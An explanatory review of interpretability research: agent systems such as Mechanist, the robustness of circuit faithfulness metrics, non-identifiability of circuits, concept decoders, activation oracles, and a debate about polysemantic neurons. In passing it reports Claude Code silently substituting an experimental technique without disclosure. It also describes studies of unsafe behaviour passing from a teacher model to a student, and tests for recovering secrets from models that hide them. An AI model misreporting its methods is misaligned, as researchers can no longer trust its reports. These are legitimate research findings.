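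The search was cheap. Annotating a similarly pruned graph of a capital-city question costs about five cents, so 1,000 graphs would cost about $50, plus the cost of the ratings. People would need at least 1,000 hours, at one to two hours per graph. But we can't judge how good the filter is from this result, because nobody knows how many interesting graphs were among the other 990. Reviewing ten random graphs would have given a useful comparison. If two of those had also been interesting, GPT-5.4's ratings would have added nothing.

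Although no person chose the question about rivers in advance, people chose the source of the texts, wrote the criteria for what counts as interesting, and made the final selection. A mechanism they didn't think to describe in the criteria could easily have received a low rating.

### From a topic to a finding

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, give their agents much more to do. A user supplies a topic, which can be as broad as improving the safety of language models through mechanistic interpretability. A coordinating program then calls four agents in turn:

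1. The hypothesis agent searches a database of about 13,000 studies of AI mechanisms and another of 43 million papers from 26 fields, and proposes hypotheses.
2. The experiment agent chooses the data, models, methods and metrics, makes a quick check that the setup works, and runs the experiment.
3. The verification agent checks that the reported numbers come from completed experiments. If the results support a conclusion, it tests whether the conclusion survives a change of method, dataset or model.
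4. The iteration agent considers this feedback and a separate review by GPT-5.4. If there is a problem, it sends the work back to the first or second agent, until the results hold up or the budget for revisions runs out.

The experiment agent draws on a library of 32 methods in eleven families. The library includes ACDC, EAP-IG, activation patching and attribution patching, so an agent can now choose from search algorithms that researchers once ran themselves. Each method comes with working code and notes on when to use it, how it tends to fail and what to try next. According to one note, for instance, a component can have large activations without being needed for the behaviour.

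Three annotators checked 100 records in the database of AI mechanisms and found over 90% of them accurate. Three experts also scored attempts by Mechanist, Claude Code and AI Scientist, an earlier system for autonomous research, to reproduce 16 recent interpretability papers. Each system received only a paper's claim and had to design an experiment to test it. Mechanist scored 87.2% for its use of data, 83.3% for experimental design, 92.2% for execution and 86.5% for analysis. These scores were about 9% to 13% higher than Claude Code's and 31% to 38% higher than AI Scientist's.

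Two language-model judges also ranked Mechanist first, but by a smaller margin. Wang, Fang and colleagues think the human experts were better at noticing subtle methodological errors. In one experiment that required a particular steering technique, Mechanist used it, but Claude Code substituted another without disclosing the change.

These reproductions are the best-checked part of the project, but they gave the agents the least freedom, because someone else had chosen the question and the systems knew which conclusion they were supposed to reach. Mechanist formed its own hypotheses in four more open case studies, but the main text reports no comparable human scoring of their findings. When the researchers compared the quality of hypotheses from the three systems, a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did the scoring.

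### Belief heads

A case study of how models handle conflicts between facts and people's beliefs shows why human checking would be valuable. Suppose a prompt states that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is in New Jersey. A model should answer "New Jersey" if asked where the final is and "Los Angeles" if asked what James believes. Models often confuse the two. Mechanist looked for the attention heads responsible in Pythia-1B, a small open model, and set their outputs to zero.

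| Heads set to zero | Accuracy on the fact | Accuracy on the person's belief |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| 4.1 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| 7.5, 9.1 and 12.1 | 0.21 | 1.00 |

Removing random heads made little difference, and the model's general ability to predict text barely declined in either case. Wang, Fang and colleagues describe this as a "mechanism theory of belief", in which separate heads handle the model's own knowledge and the beliefs of others.

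The numbers clearly show that the heads have different effects, but it is less certain that the heads deal with beliefs. In these prompts, the right answer about James's belief is a phrase that has just appeared in the text, while the right answer about the fact is not. Heads 7.5, 9.1 and 12.1 might suppress copying in general. Without them, the model may simply repeat the statement in the prompt, which would produce the last row of the table. One could test this with a conflicting statement that is nobody's belief, such as a misprint in a brochure.

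Mechanist then used the heads to improve the models. A small classifier identified the type of question, and the software amplified the matching heads. The net gain was 15.3 percentage points in a 410-million-parameter model, 8.8 in Pythia-1B and 3.5 in a 2.8-billion-parameter model. Adding a hint to the prompt gained at most 3.1 points. The intervention works, at least in small models, but this doesn't settle which explanation is right, because it would also work if the heads only promoted or suppressed copied words.

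The same applies to a case study on Evo 2, a model that generates DNA sequences. Mechanist searched the descriptions of existing sparse-autoencoder features for one related to alpha helices, a coiled shape common in proteins, and activated it while Evo 2 generated sequences. The average predicted helix content rose from 43.8% to 56.6%, and steering a random feature had no such effect. This is a useful way to control the model, but it doesn't show how Evo 2 normally determines the shape of a protein.

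In another case study, Mechanist trained a "teacher" model to give unsafe laboratory advice, used GPT-4o to keep only its safe answers, and trained a "student" on those. The student gave unsafe responses to 48.6% of test questions, compared with 18.3% for a student with an ordinary teacher. The study was about subliminal learning, which usually involves a teacher and a student that start from the same base model. The main text gives Qwen3.5-9B as the base of both, but the appendix lists the teacher as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. This may be a writing error. If the base models did differ, the result needs another explanation, possibly that GPT-4o missed some subtly bad advice.

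Wang, Fang and colleagues themselves advise against running Mechanist without people. They recommend that users set the goals and success criteria, and they call human involvement an important safeguard for reliable findings.

### Checks against code and data

A reader who has only the write-up can't tell whether such a discrepancy is a slip, so Bai and colleagues had MechEvalAgent run the code as well. It checked 30 projects. Ten were agents' replications of published studies, and ten were repositories written by people. In the other ten, agents had received only a broad goal, such as finding circuits related to sarcasm, and had to form their own hypotheses. On open questions like these, a good agent must report when it has found nothing.

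Both the research agent and the checker used Scribe, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire that lets agents work in notebooks, where the code, its output and any errors stay visible. The checker answered a list of yes-or-no questions about whether the conclusions followed from the results, whether the code ran and gave the same numbers again, and whether the finding held for another model or new data.

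Over 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. The human repositories had similar problems. Some failures were serious. One project's validation code checked only whether items were on a list, not whether they were valid for the task. In other cases, files were missing, or the write-up didn't explain how the researchers had selected their data.

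However, the totals make the research look worse than it is. A project passed a check only if it passed in all three of the checker's runs, and one failed check was enough to count against the project. Many failures were programming errors, such as missing packages or tables of the wrong shape, and the research agents often fixed these a few steps later.

Running the code made the checks much better. MechEvalAgent agreed with human experts more than 80% of the time. Versions that could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it, agreed about 45% of the time on average. These versions tended to fail too many projects.

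The human standard was fairly weak. Three of the paper's authors served as the experts, and only one of them assessed each project. Each assessment took 2.2 hours on average, and the experts still missed many of the problems that the software found. That much time is manageable for one project, but it would be a serious obstacle for a team whose agents produce dozens a week.

Someone could do a thorough audit of this kind on the belief study, reproduce every number in the table and confirm the results in another model, and still not know whether the heads handle beliefs or copied words. To find out, a person or an agent has to think of the copying explanation and write prompts for which the two explanations predict different results.

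## How far a circuit depends on the analyst's choices

Rerunning a project's code can only confirm a number. Finding out whether the number depends on how the researchers set up the test requires keeping the model fixed and varying the analysis. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, did this with the IOI circuit, which Wang and colleagues had reported to recover 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. Under other settings that seem just as reasonable, the same circuit scored above 100% or below 0%.

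### Six choices behind one score

Miller and colleagues list six decisions that go into a faithfulness test.

| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| Size of the units | Heads and MLP layers, single neurons, or sparse features |
| What to replace | A unit's whole output (a node), one connection (an edge), or a full path from input to output |
| Replacement value | Zeros, random noise, an average, or the value from a corrupted prompt |
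| Positions | Every token, or only those where the circuit claims no role for the unit |
| Direction | Damage a clean run, or repair a corrupted one |
| Target | The circuit, or everything outside it |

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of whole heads with averages, position by position. When Miller and colleagues replaced edges instead, the scores rose substantially, and the median was well over 100%. A score over 100% means that the circuit prefers the right name more strongly than the full model does, so it is not a better result than 100%. This is a problem for the published circuit because it specifies particular connections at particular positions, and the edge test matches that description more closely than the original test did. Using values from corrupted prompts gave lower scores than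 using averages, although for edges the difference was not statistically significant. Replacing values at every position also lowered the scores.

A circuit's score also depends on whether the analyst averages over prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 / 2.5 = 100%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Dividing first also gave substantially higher scores on the real data.

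The circuit's scores also varied widely between prompts. They were higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence, and the middle half of the scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points. On a few prompts the circuit scored tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. The circuit may therefore match the model on average while behaving quite differently on many individual sentences.

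The scores of other circuits also depend on the analyst's choices. In one test, Pythia-2.8B has to recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Replacing every component's output with its average reduces accuracy to about 33%, the level of chance. Using outputs from a prompt about an athlete in another sport instead reduces it to 0%, because those outputs point to a wrong answer. An accuracy of 20% would therefore be below the baseline with averages but well above it with the other prompt's outputs. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports one circuit with a faithfulness of 3.48 and another with 0.07, where 1 would match the full model. When the researchers lowered the threshold for including features, the score moved slowly and unevenly towards 1.

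Seth and colleagues warn that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods, so their library runs six checks on a circuit. An analyst can then see when the checks disagree, but still has to decide what to conclude.

### What the corrupted prompt asks

Some of this variation isn't error, because different replacement values ask different questions. Take this pair of IOI prompts:

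- Clean: "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for"
- Corrupted: "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for"

The clean and corrupted prompts use different names, and only the clean prompt repeats one. Both prompts require a name next, so the search leaves out any component that detects this requirement. If the analyst instead corrupts the prompt by changing only the second "John" to "Mary", both prompts repeat a name, and the search also leaves out components that only signal that some name occurred twice.

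| Replacement | What it removes | What the circuit has to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Three unrelated names | The identity of the names and the repetition | How the model picks the right name, given that a name is due |
| "Mary" for the second "John" | Which name is the repeated one | How the model tracks the repeated name, given that there is one |
| Zeros | Everything the component carries | The whole task, including the expectation of a name |

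The same issue explains why ACDC recovered the circuits of two compiled toy models perfectly when it replaced edges with zeros but did badly when it used corrupted values. In the model that computes the running fraction of "x" tokens, the edge from the input to the attention head carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same in every prompt. Replacing that edge with its corrupted value changes nothing, while replacing it with zeros breaks the model. Conmy and colleagues had counted the edge as part of the true circuit. When Miller and colleagues redefined the true circuit as the edges that matter under corrupted values, ACDC and two other algorithms recovered both circuits perfectly.

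### Two circuits that pass the same test

Fixing every setting still doesn't guarantee a single answer. Consider an invented network with inputs A and B, each 0 or 1, that should output 1 when exactly one input is 1. This function is called XOR. The network has four neurons:

- h₁ is 1 if A or B is 1 (or both)
- h₂ is 1 if A and B are both 1
- h₃ is 1 if A is 1 and B is 0
- h₄ is 1 if B is 1 and A is 0

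It outputs 1 when h₁ − h₂ + h₃ + h₄ is greater than 0.5.

| A, B | h₁ − h₂ | h₃ + h₄ | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a researcher deletes h₃ and h₄, the remaining circuit gets all four cases right, and she would conclude that the network checks for "at least one, but not both". If she deletes h₁ and h₂ instead, the remaining circuit also gets all four right, but she would conclude that the network checks for "A without B, or B without A". The two circuits have no neurons in common.

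Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in trained networks small enough to check exhaustively. In an XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons, they found 85 circuits that reproduced the output perfectly. When they interpreted each neuron as a logic gate, they found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit. For example, if a neuron's value is the number of its two inputs that equal 1, it is an OR gate with a threshold between 0 and 1, and an AND gate with a threshold between 1 and 2.

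The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for places where the network might implement them. This did not single out one explanation either, as they found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but not to one.

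These counts probably include many near-duplicates, since adding one harmless connection to a perfect circuit makes another perfect circuit. The networks are also tiny. But choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation, and Méloux and colleagues reasonably ask anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models to explain why.

### How much circuits vary in language models

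Although nobody can list every circuit in a language model, researchers can repeat a search and check whether the result changes. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) did this in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, using EAP-IG on IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They measured the overlap between circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number found in either.

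| What changed between searches | Average overlap | Prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts redrawn at random from the same dataset | 0.561 | 44% |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Rephrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

For the first row, the researchers drew 100 datasets with replacement, so each dataset repeats some prompts and leaves out about a third. The less varied data may be why the overlap is lower than with entirely new prompts. The third row isn't quite comparable with the others because the researchers did not rephrase the agreement prompts.

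Changing the settings had larger effects. On Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama model, two versions of EAP-IG returned circuits of 28 and 10 edges that shared only three of 35 distinct edges, an overlap of 0.09. The versions differed in how they combined scores across prompts and in the replacement value. Both circuits disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the prompts, so neither is preferable on error rate. On IOI, two methods returned circuits of nine and six edges that shared a single edge, but both failed to match the model on 69% of prompts. Because both circuits are poor, this is much weaker evidence that several good ones exist.

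The circuits found in GPT-2 small also depended on how strongly the researchers corrupted the prompts. They added random noise to the token representations, and the overlap between the resulting circuits was most erratic at a noise amplitude of about 0.2.

To find out how much of the instability came from EAP's approximations, Méloux and colleagues also computed exact patching effects in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across prompts was typically about half the effect's average size, while the standard deviation of EAP's estimates was often larger than their average. So an edge does matter more on some prompts than on others, and EAP adds noise to that variation. The researchers caution that unstable results are consistent with there being several valid circuits but don't prove it.

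They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 redrawn datasets. Seth and colleagues, by contrast, describe the circuits from EAP and EAP-IG as highly stable when the data changes. The results may differ partly because Seth and colleagues' library scores components rather than edges, and two circuits can use the same heads but connect them differently.

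When two searches return different circuits, the model may be using different mechanisms or the search may have made arbitrary choices. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a copying task, in which the model is given "A B C D … A B C" and has to continue with "D". They used five sets of tokens, four from frequency bands ranging from rare to common and one mixed set as a control, and ran ACDC three times on each set in each of five Pythia models. The 75 circuits suggested that models handle rare and common tokens differently, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger.

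However, edges found only for one band also helped on the others. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most bands were enough for at least 99% of the circuit's performance. Swapping internal values between bands also worked. The researchers call the apparent difference "phantom specialization". When two connections do the same job, tiny differences in their measured effects may decide which one ACDC keeps. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The tests detected the difference in the six transformers where ablations had shown that the rules used different components.

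A common scoring shortcut would have hidden much of this. Many evaluations keep all of a head's outgoing edges if the circuit includes even one of them. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. But in Miller and colleagues' tests on IOI, keeping only the selected edges gave higher scores, so researchers can't correct for the shortcut by subtracting a fixed amount.

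### Prompt spans marked by a language model

Some of these choices are already automated. Most search algorithms add up an edge's scores over all token positions, so effects of +5 at one position and −5 at another cancel out. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured how much this cancellation matters on IOI in GPT-2 small. It changed 17.1% of the edges in the top 1%, compared with 3.9% when they used different subsets of the data.

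Keeping the positions separate is simple if every prompt has the same length. Otherwise someone has to mark which words correspond, for example that "war" in one sentence plays the same role as "Black Plague" in another. Wang and colleagues had marked five positions by hand for IOI, including the two mentions of the subject and the end of the sentence. Haklay and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet do this for whole prompts:

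1. The language model reads three samples of prompts and proposes a set of labelled spans for each.
2. It merges the three proposals. The spans must cover every token and come in the same order in every prompt.
3. It applies the labels to the dataset. Software discards prompts with invalid labels and accepts the run only if at least 90% are valid.

In one version, the language model also received a mask of the tokens that most affect the studied model's answer, estimated from gradients. With the mask, it separated the first two digits of the start year in a Greater-Than prompt from the last two, as people had done, whereas without the mask it put all four into one span. The task requires this separation because the answer depends on the last two digits.

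Circuits built on the masked version's spans predicted the same next token as the full model about as often as circuits built on human spans. On IOI in Llama-3-8B they did so slightly more often, possibly because the human spans had been designed for GPT-2 small. Three runs of the pipeline usually produced at least one result that passed the validity check. GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B did not meet that standard, though all of these models are now old.

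This is good evidence that a language model can do the marking. The remaining human choices are harder to see because they are now in the instructions and thresholds. In a test of gender bias, for example, Haklay and colleagues note that different kinds of corrupted prompt would bring out different components. Averaging over four kinds to avoid favouring one was also their choice.

### Rules for accepting a circuit

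Stricter standards of proof could rule out some of the competing circuits. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that researchers often patch a set of components, see the output change and call the set "the" mechanism. The experiment shows only that this intervention is enough to change the output. Other components might do the same, and the patched ones might not be necessary for the behaviour. The paper endorses Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to patch in both directions as a practical step towards justifying claims about "the" mechanism.

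Long (2025), in *Triangulation as an Acceptance Rule for Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposes accepting a circuit only if removing it damages the behaviour (necessity), it can produce the behaviour (sufficiency), and the result holds across inputs that differ in form but not in meaning (invariance). For the multilingual models Long has in mind, these inputs could be the same question in several languages. The related abstract *Towards Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability* requires the effects of interventions to keep the same direction and be large enough for every variant of the input.

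In the XOR example, each two-neuron circuit is sufficient but not necessary, because the network still works without it, so triangulation would reject both circuits. The four neurons together would pass the first two conditions, which is the right result because the network computes the answer twice. The three name movers in the IOI circuit would also look unnecessary on their own, because the backup heads compensate for their removal.

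The rule would not end disagreement over settings, because analysts would still have to decide how much damage shows that a component is necessary and which rephrasings preserve meaning. An active and a passive sentence may describe the same event, but there could be good reason for a model to process them differently, and a circuit that fails on one might still be a correct account of the other.

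### Purpose, statistics and compute

Some choices have a right answer once the claim is clear. As Miller and colleagues argue, anyone who claims that particular edges matter should test those edges, and should test them at specific positions if the claim specifies positions.

More data and compute can settle other choices. Larger samples give steadier averages, and repeated searches show which edges appear only by chance. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend keeping the edges that most runs select. Exact patching removes the noise that EAP adds, but it needs two runs of the model for every edge and prompt. For GPT-2 small, with about 32,000 edges and 500 prompts, that would take 32 million runs.

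Whether an IOI circuit should include the computation that predicts a name, or heads that make the model worse at the task, depends on what the researcher wants to explain. So does the level of detail, such as the number of clusters in ADAG. More data can't settle these choices. Researchers can also describe a mechanism as something other than a circuit. Barez and colleagues mention work from the 1990s that sorted a recurrent network's internal values into a few states and described the network as moving between them.

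Further tests can reduce non-identifiability by eliminating some explanations, but several may pass every test. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where two formulations assume different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. They suggest that having several explanations may be acceptable if the goal is to predict or control a model. Even for those goals, it can matter which circuits a researcher has found. Either half of the XOR network is enough to predict its output, but someone who wants to switch the behaviour off has to find both.

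## Arguments over whether the two approaches are rivals

Researchers disagree about whether circuits are worth tracing and how much of the work people should do, because someone who only wants to predict a model needs less of an explanation than someone who wants to change it. In ADAG, circuit tracing and automated description are stages of one process. Other teams train a model to answer questions about activations without tracing a circuit. Nick Cammarata, who started OpenAI's 2023 project to label neurons and now works at Goodfire, thinks researchers gave up on single neurons because they hadn't looked at them carefully enough. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind would choose between methods by how much they help on a practical task.

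### Putting a circuit into words

Arora and colleagues argue in the ADAG paper that much of the work remains after researchers have found and verified a circuit. A graph of several hundred neurons may be correct, but the reader still doesn't know what each neuron does, whether the steps form an algorithm a person could follow, or what the graph implies about other outputs. Researchers used to work this out separately for each circuit by reading examples and running more interventions. ADAG has language models write and score the descriptions instead, and Arora and colleagues consider such automation necessary for circuit tracing to be useful in practice. If they are right, each approach depends on the other, because descriptions of isolated parts don't explain a behaviour and few people can use a circuit without descriptions of its parts.

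A fluent description can make a wrong or empty explanation look finished, while a graph without labels is visibly unexplained. For addition problems, Patel and colleagues' pipeline produced tidy groups that scored well but revealed almost nothing about how the model adds.

Treating description as a later stage therefore works only if a test can identify bad descriptions, and steering can provide such a test. A steering experiment, not a description score, showed that ADAG's "Sacramento S-capitals" group was a broad group for capitals.

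### Predictive concept decoders

Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann of the research lab Transluce, who both worked on ADAG, had earlier helped develop a method that does not use circuits. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability agents are limited by their off-the-shelf language models, which were not trained for this kind of work. They instead train a system to predict a model's behaviour from its activations. This training is possible because software can check each prediction against text or behaviour.

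The system consists of an encoder and a decoder. At each token, the encoder takes the activations a from one layer of the studied model, scores 32,768 learned concepts, and keeps only the k highest scores:

a′ = W_emb · TopK(W_enc a + b).

W_enc holds the direction of each concept, b is an offset, and W_emb turns the remaining scores back into a list of numbers that the decoder can read. For example, if k = 2 and the scores are 7 for "explosives", 5 for "violence", 3 for "chemistry" and 1 for "cooking", the encoder keeps the 7 and the 5 and sets the others to zero.

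The decoder is a copy of the studied model with a small set of extra trained weights. It receives the encoder's output and a question in ordinary language. Since the encoder never receives the question, it has to learn concepts that are useful for many questions. The decoder gets information about the original activations only through those few concepts.

Training has two steps:

1. **Pretraining.** The researchers cut passages of web text into three segments of 16 tokens each. Llama 3.1 8B processes the first two, and the encoder compresses its activations on the middle segment into 16 concepts per token. The decoder then has to predict the last segment. This trains both parts together and needs no labelled data.
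2. **Fine-tuning.** The researchers freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about what Llama assumes about a user, such as whether the user is married.

During a pretraining run on 72 million tokens, nearly a third of the concepts stopped activating. Huang and colleagues added a term to the training objective that pushes inactive concepts towards the current activations, which kept more than 90% of them in use.

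To test the decoder, Huang and colleagues held back questions about the user's gender and age during fine-tuning. With at least 36 million tokens of pretraining, it answered these about as accurately as LatentQA, an earlier method in which the decoder reads the complete activations. Using only 16 concepts per token therefore caused little loss of accuracy on these questions, although the researchers report that it does lower accuracy on some more complex tasks. A version that used the features of an ordinary sparse autoencoder did poorly. More pretraining data also made the concepts easier to describe, but the improvement levelled off at around 100 million tokens. As the amount of data grew, the features of sparse autoencoders with 50 active at a time became easier to describe than the concepts.

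A user can check the decoder's answer by looking at the concepts behind it, which a separate system has described in words. For example, when Llama refuses a harmful request, it typically cites the user's safety, but the decoder's answer is legal liability. Huang and colleagues looked up the active concepts and found some about liability. This is stronger evidence than the decoder's answer alone, but those concepts might be active simply because the request raises legal questions, while something else causes the refusal. Suppressing them and seeing whether Llama still refuses would test this. Huang and colleagues call applications of this kind speculative.

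A person also has to interpret the concept descriptions. In one example, the system message implies that the user is male, and the user asks about hormonal imbalances. The descriptions of the concepts that helped the decoder mention the names "Jeff" and "Luis", which don't appear in the conversation, so a person has to notice that both are men's names.

### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built on LatentQA without adding a bottleneck. Their oracles are language models fine-tuned to accept a model's activations as part of a prompt. The prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, the software adds an activation v from the studied model to the oracle's own activation h:

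h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖.

The software scales v to the same length as h before adding it, so activations from different layers don't need separate adjustment. For example, if h has length 10 and v has length 50, the software shrinks v to length 10.

The researchers trained the oracles on about a million examples of three kinds. In some, the oracle answers questions about the studied model's instructions, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate. In others, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true. In the rest, it predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations it receives. Adding more kinds of data usually helped, and the full mixture gave the best result in ten of twelve combinations of model and test.

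Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models with known secrets. In one test, based on the game Taboo, 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle had trained only on activations from the original Gemma, yet it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another test, Llama 3.3 70B follows hidden instructions given in an encoded form. The oracle identified the instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the earlier method. Across four kinds of test, the oracles matched or beat every earlier method that used internals, and on three they also matched or beat methods that only prompt the model.

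These results are impressive for such a simple procedure, since the user asks one question where earlier methods needed up to four steps. Still, about four in five of the Taboo answers were wrong. The researchers could tell which answers were wrong because they knew the words, but someone investigating a model with an unknown secret could not.

Researchers can use a known secret to check an oracle without a circuit, but only if the oracle can't find the secret in the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and base its answer on that. For example, if the activations come from a sad letter, an oracle that recovers a few of the words can correctly answer "sad" from those words alone. Taboo is a good test in this respect because the secret word isn't in the prompt. The hidden instructions are a weaker test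 because they are in base64, a public encoding that an oracle might be able to decode if it recovered the encoded text.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* also finds problems with the training data and recommends, among other changes, using activations from several layers and text that the studied model wrote. Even a better oracle would not give the user a list of concepts to inspect. The user can instead rephrase the question, compare the answer with the model's behaviour, or run an intervention.

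Both kinds of decoder show what information the activations contain, but not how the model computed it or later uses it. These decoders compete more directly with automated descriptions than with circuits. An investigator who only wants to know whether a model has a secret may not need a circuit.

### Another look at old neurons

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several things that seem unrelated. A popular explanation is superposition, the idea that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by making unrelated concepts share neurons. In *Neural Networks are Already Clean*, an essay published on 15 October 2026, Cammarata argues that researchers, himself included, misread the evidence for this.

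Cammarata's main example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image model from 2014, that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. He had seen its image grid hundreds of times before he asked what single thing the pictures might share, and he quickly saw that it was a V shape. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. The same article says that Cammarata clarified in a 30 October revision that the neuron does still detect cats and cars.

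A review by the blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes the essay at length. One extract describes a neuron in a language model that fired mostly on "pr", but also on strings of encoded characters in web addresses and on some Bengali text. When decoded, the addresses contain words with "pr" in them, so the mixture is less arbitrary than it looks. Cammarata thinks neurons often broaden what they detect as they learn, which he calls recursive generalization. For example, one that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

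These examples support the view that careful human study finds things automated labelling misses. People had collected the right pictures and accurately described them as cats and cars, but nobody had asked the question that made sense of them. A program summarising the same pictures could easily stop at the same description. However, once someone has thought of the question, they can write it into a program's instructions. Cammarata's technique is to describe a neuron without using groups of nouns, and a language model could be told to do the same. It would be interesting to know whether a current model, given the old image grid and that instruction, also arrives at the V shape.

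Cammarata's counting was also partly automated. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he used modern AI tools when he re-examined GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project. Dean Ball notes in *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a favourable commentary in Hyperdimensional, that agents could do much of this analysis on a far larger scale. The essay therefore supports the case for human insight more strongly than the case for manual work.

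### From 1.7% to 90%

Much of the excitement was about how many neurons now seem to make sense.

| Date | Model | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons the OpenAI project could interpret | 1.7% |
| 2026 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 | About 70% |
| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles with one main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |

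A neuron in Qwen3-32B can have a positive or a negative activation, and the audit counts these two poles separately. About 7% of the poles have two related functions, and about 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

thezvi objects that the jump from 1.7% to 90% is not an apples-to-apples comparison. The two figures come from different models, count different units and use different criteria. The new figure for GPT-2 XL at least keeps the model the same, so bigger models can't explain that rise. Nor can chance, since the margin of error for a random sample of 500 is only about four percentage points. But the criterion has changed here too. The 2023 project scored a label by how well GPT-4 could predict activations from it, and a neuron with one clear meaning would fail that test if its label was poor. Some of the rise is therefore a real improvement in explanations, and some of it may come from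 a more generous definition of success.

Nanda thinks the definition is too generous. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* quotes his verdict that the essay is "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and he still considers several of its examples polysemantic. Ball's commentary unintentionally illustrates the problem with an invented neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, warships and insulin, all of which are produced in Italy. A clever reader can find a connection between many unrelated things, so finding one doesn't prove that the neuron responds to it.

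A connection becomes convincing when it predicts new cases. If Ball's neuron were real, it should respond to an Italian scooter and not to a Japanese one. The V-shape explanation makes good predictions, since the neuron responds to foxes' faces but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Testing a random sample of neurons this way, with new inputs chosen after the labels were fixed, would be more informative than the 90% figure. So would a control in which the auditors received examples mixed from several neurons. If they often found one main function in these mixtures too, the criterion would be too loose.

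Other research is divided. *NeuronScope* (2026) starts from the opposite assumption, that many neurons respond to several unrelated patterns and that any single description of them is bound to be vague. Its agents refine each description using feedback from the neuron's activations. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues found that polysemantic features transfer between models, which suggests, as Cammarata argues, that the mixtures aren't random. But they describe the associations as "not-fully-intelligible". A commenter on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* suggests that a model may be using a concept the researcher lacks. A researcher who hadn't studied thermodynamics might call something in a model polysemantic because it responds to both heat and the mixing of two gases, when it tracks entropy.

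According to Hindustan Times, Nanda also thinks that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does but will find it hard to guarantee that they have the full picture. A neuron for pointed objects could have a different role when it fires together with another neuron. If researchers did not understand 2% to 4% of the roughly 200 neurons in a grammar circuit like the one in Llama, four to eight neurons would be unexplained, and these could include the ones that matter.

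According to IBTimes UK, Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the language-model audit preliminary, and a technical paper is still to come. He also suggests that studying a network's own mechanisms might be most of what interpretability needs, but labels this idea highly speculative. His account of neurons still involves circuits. In a passage quoted by Hyperdimensional, he recommends asking which signals a neuron passes on and which it blocks. Answering this requires tracing connections, for example with the neuron graphs of Arora and colleagues.

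### Usefulness as the test

The Google DeepMind team would first ask what circuit discovery is useful for. The team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems that matter directly for the safety of advanced AI. It measures progress with proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for a safety goal that researchers can't yet test. It recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering or reading the model's written reasoning, and developing more complicated ones only when those fail.

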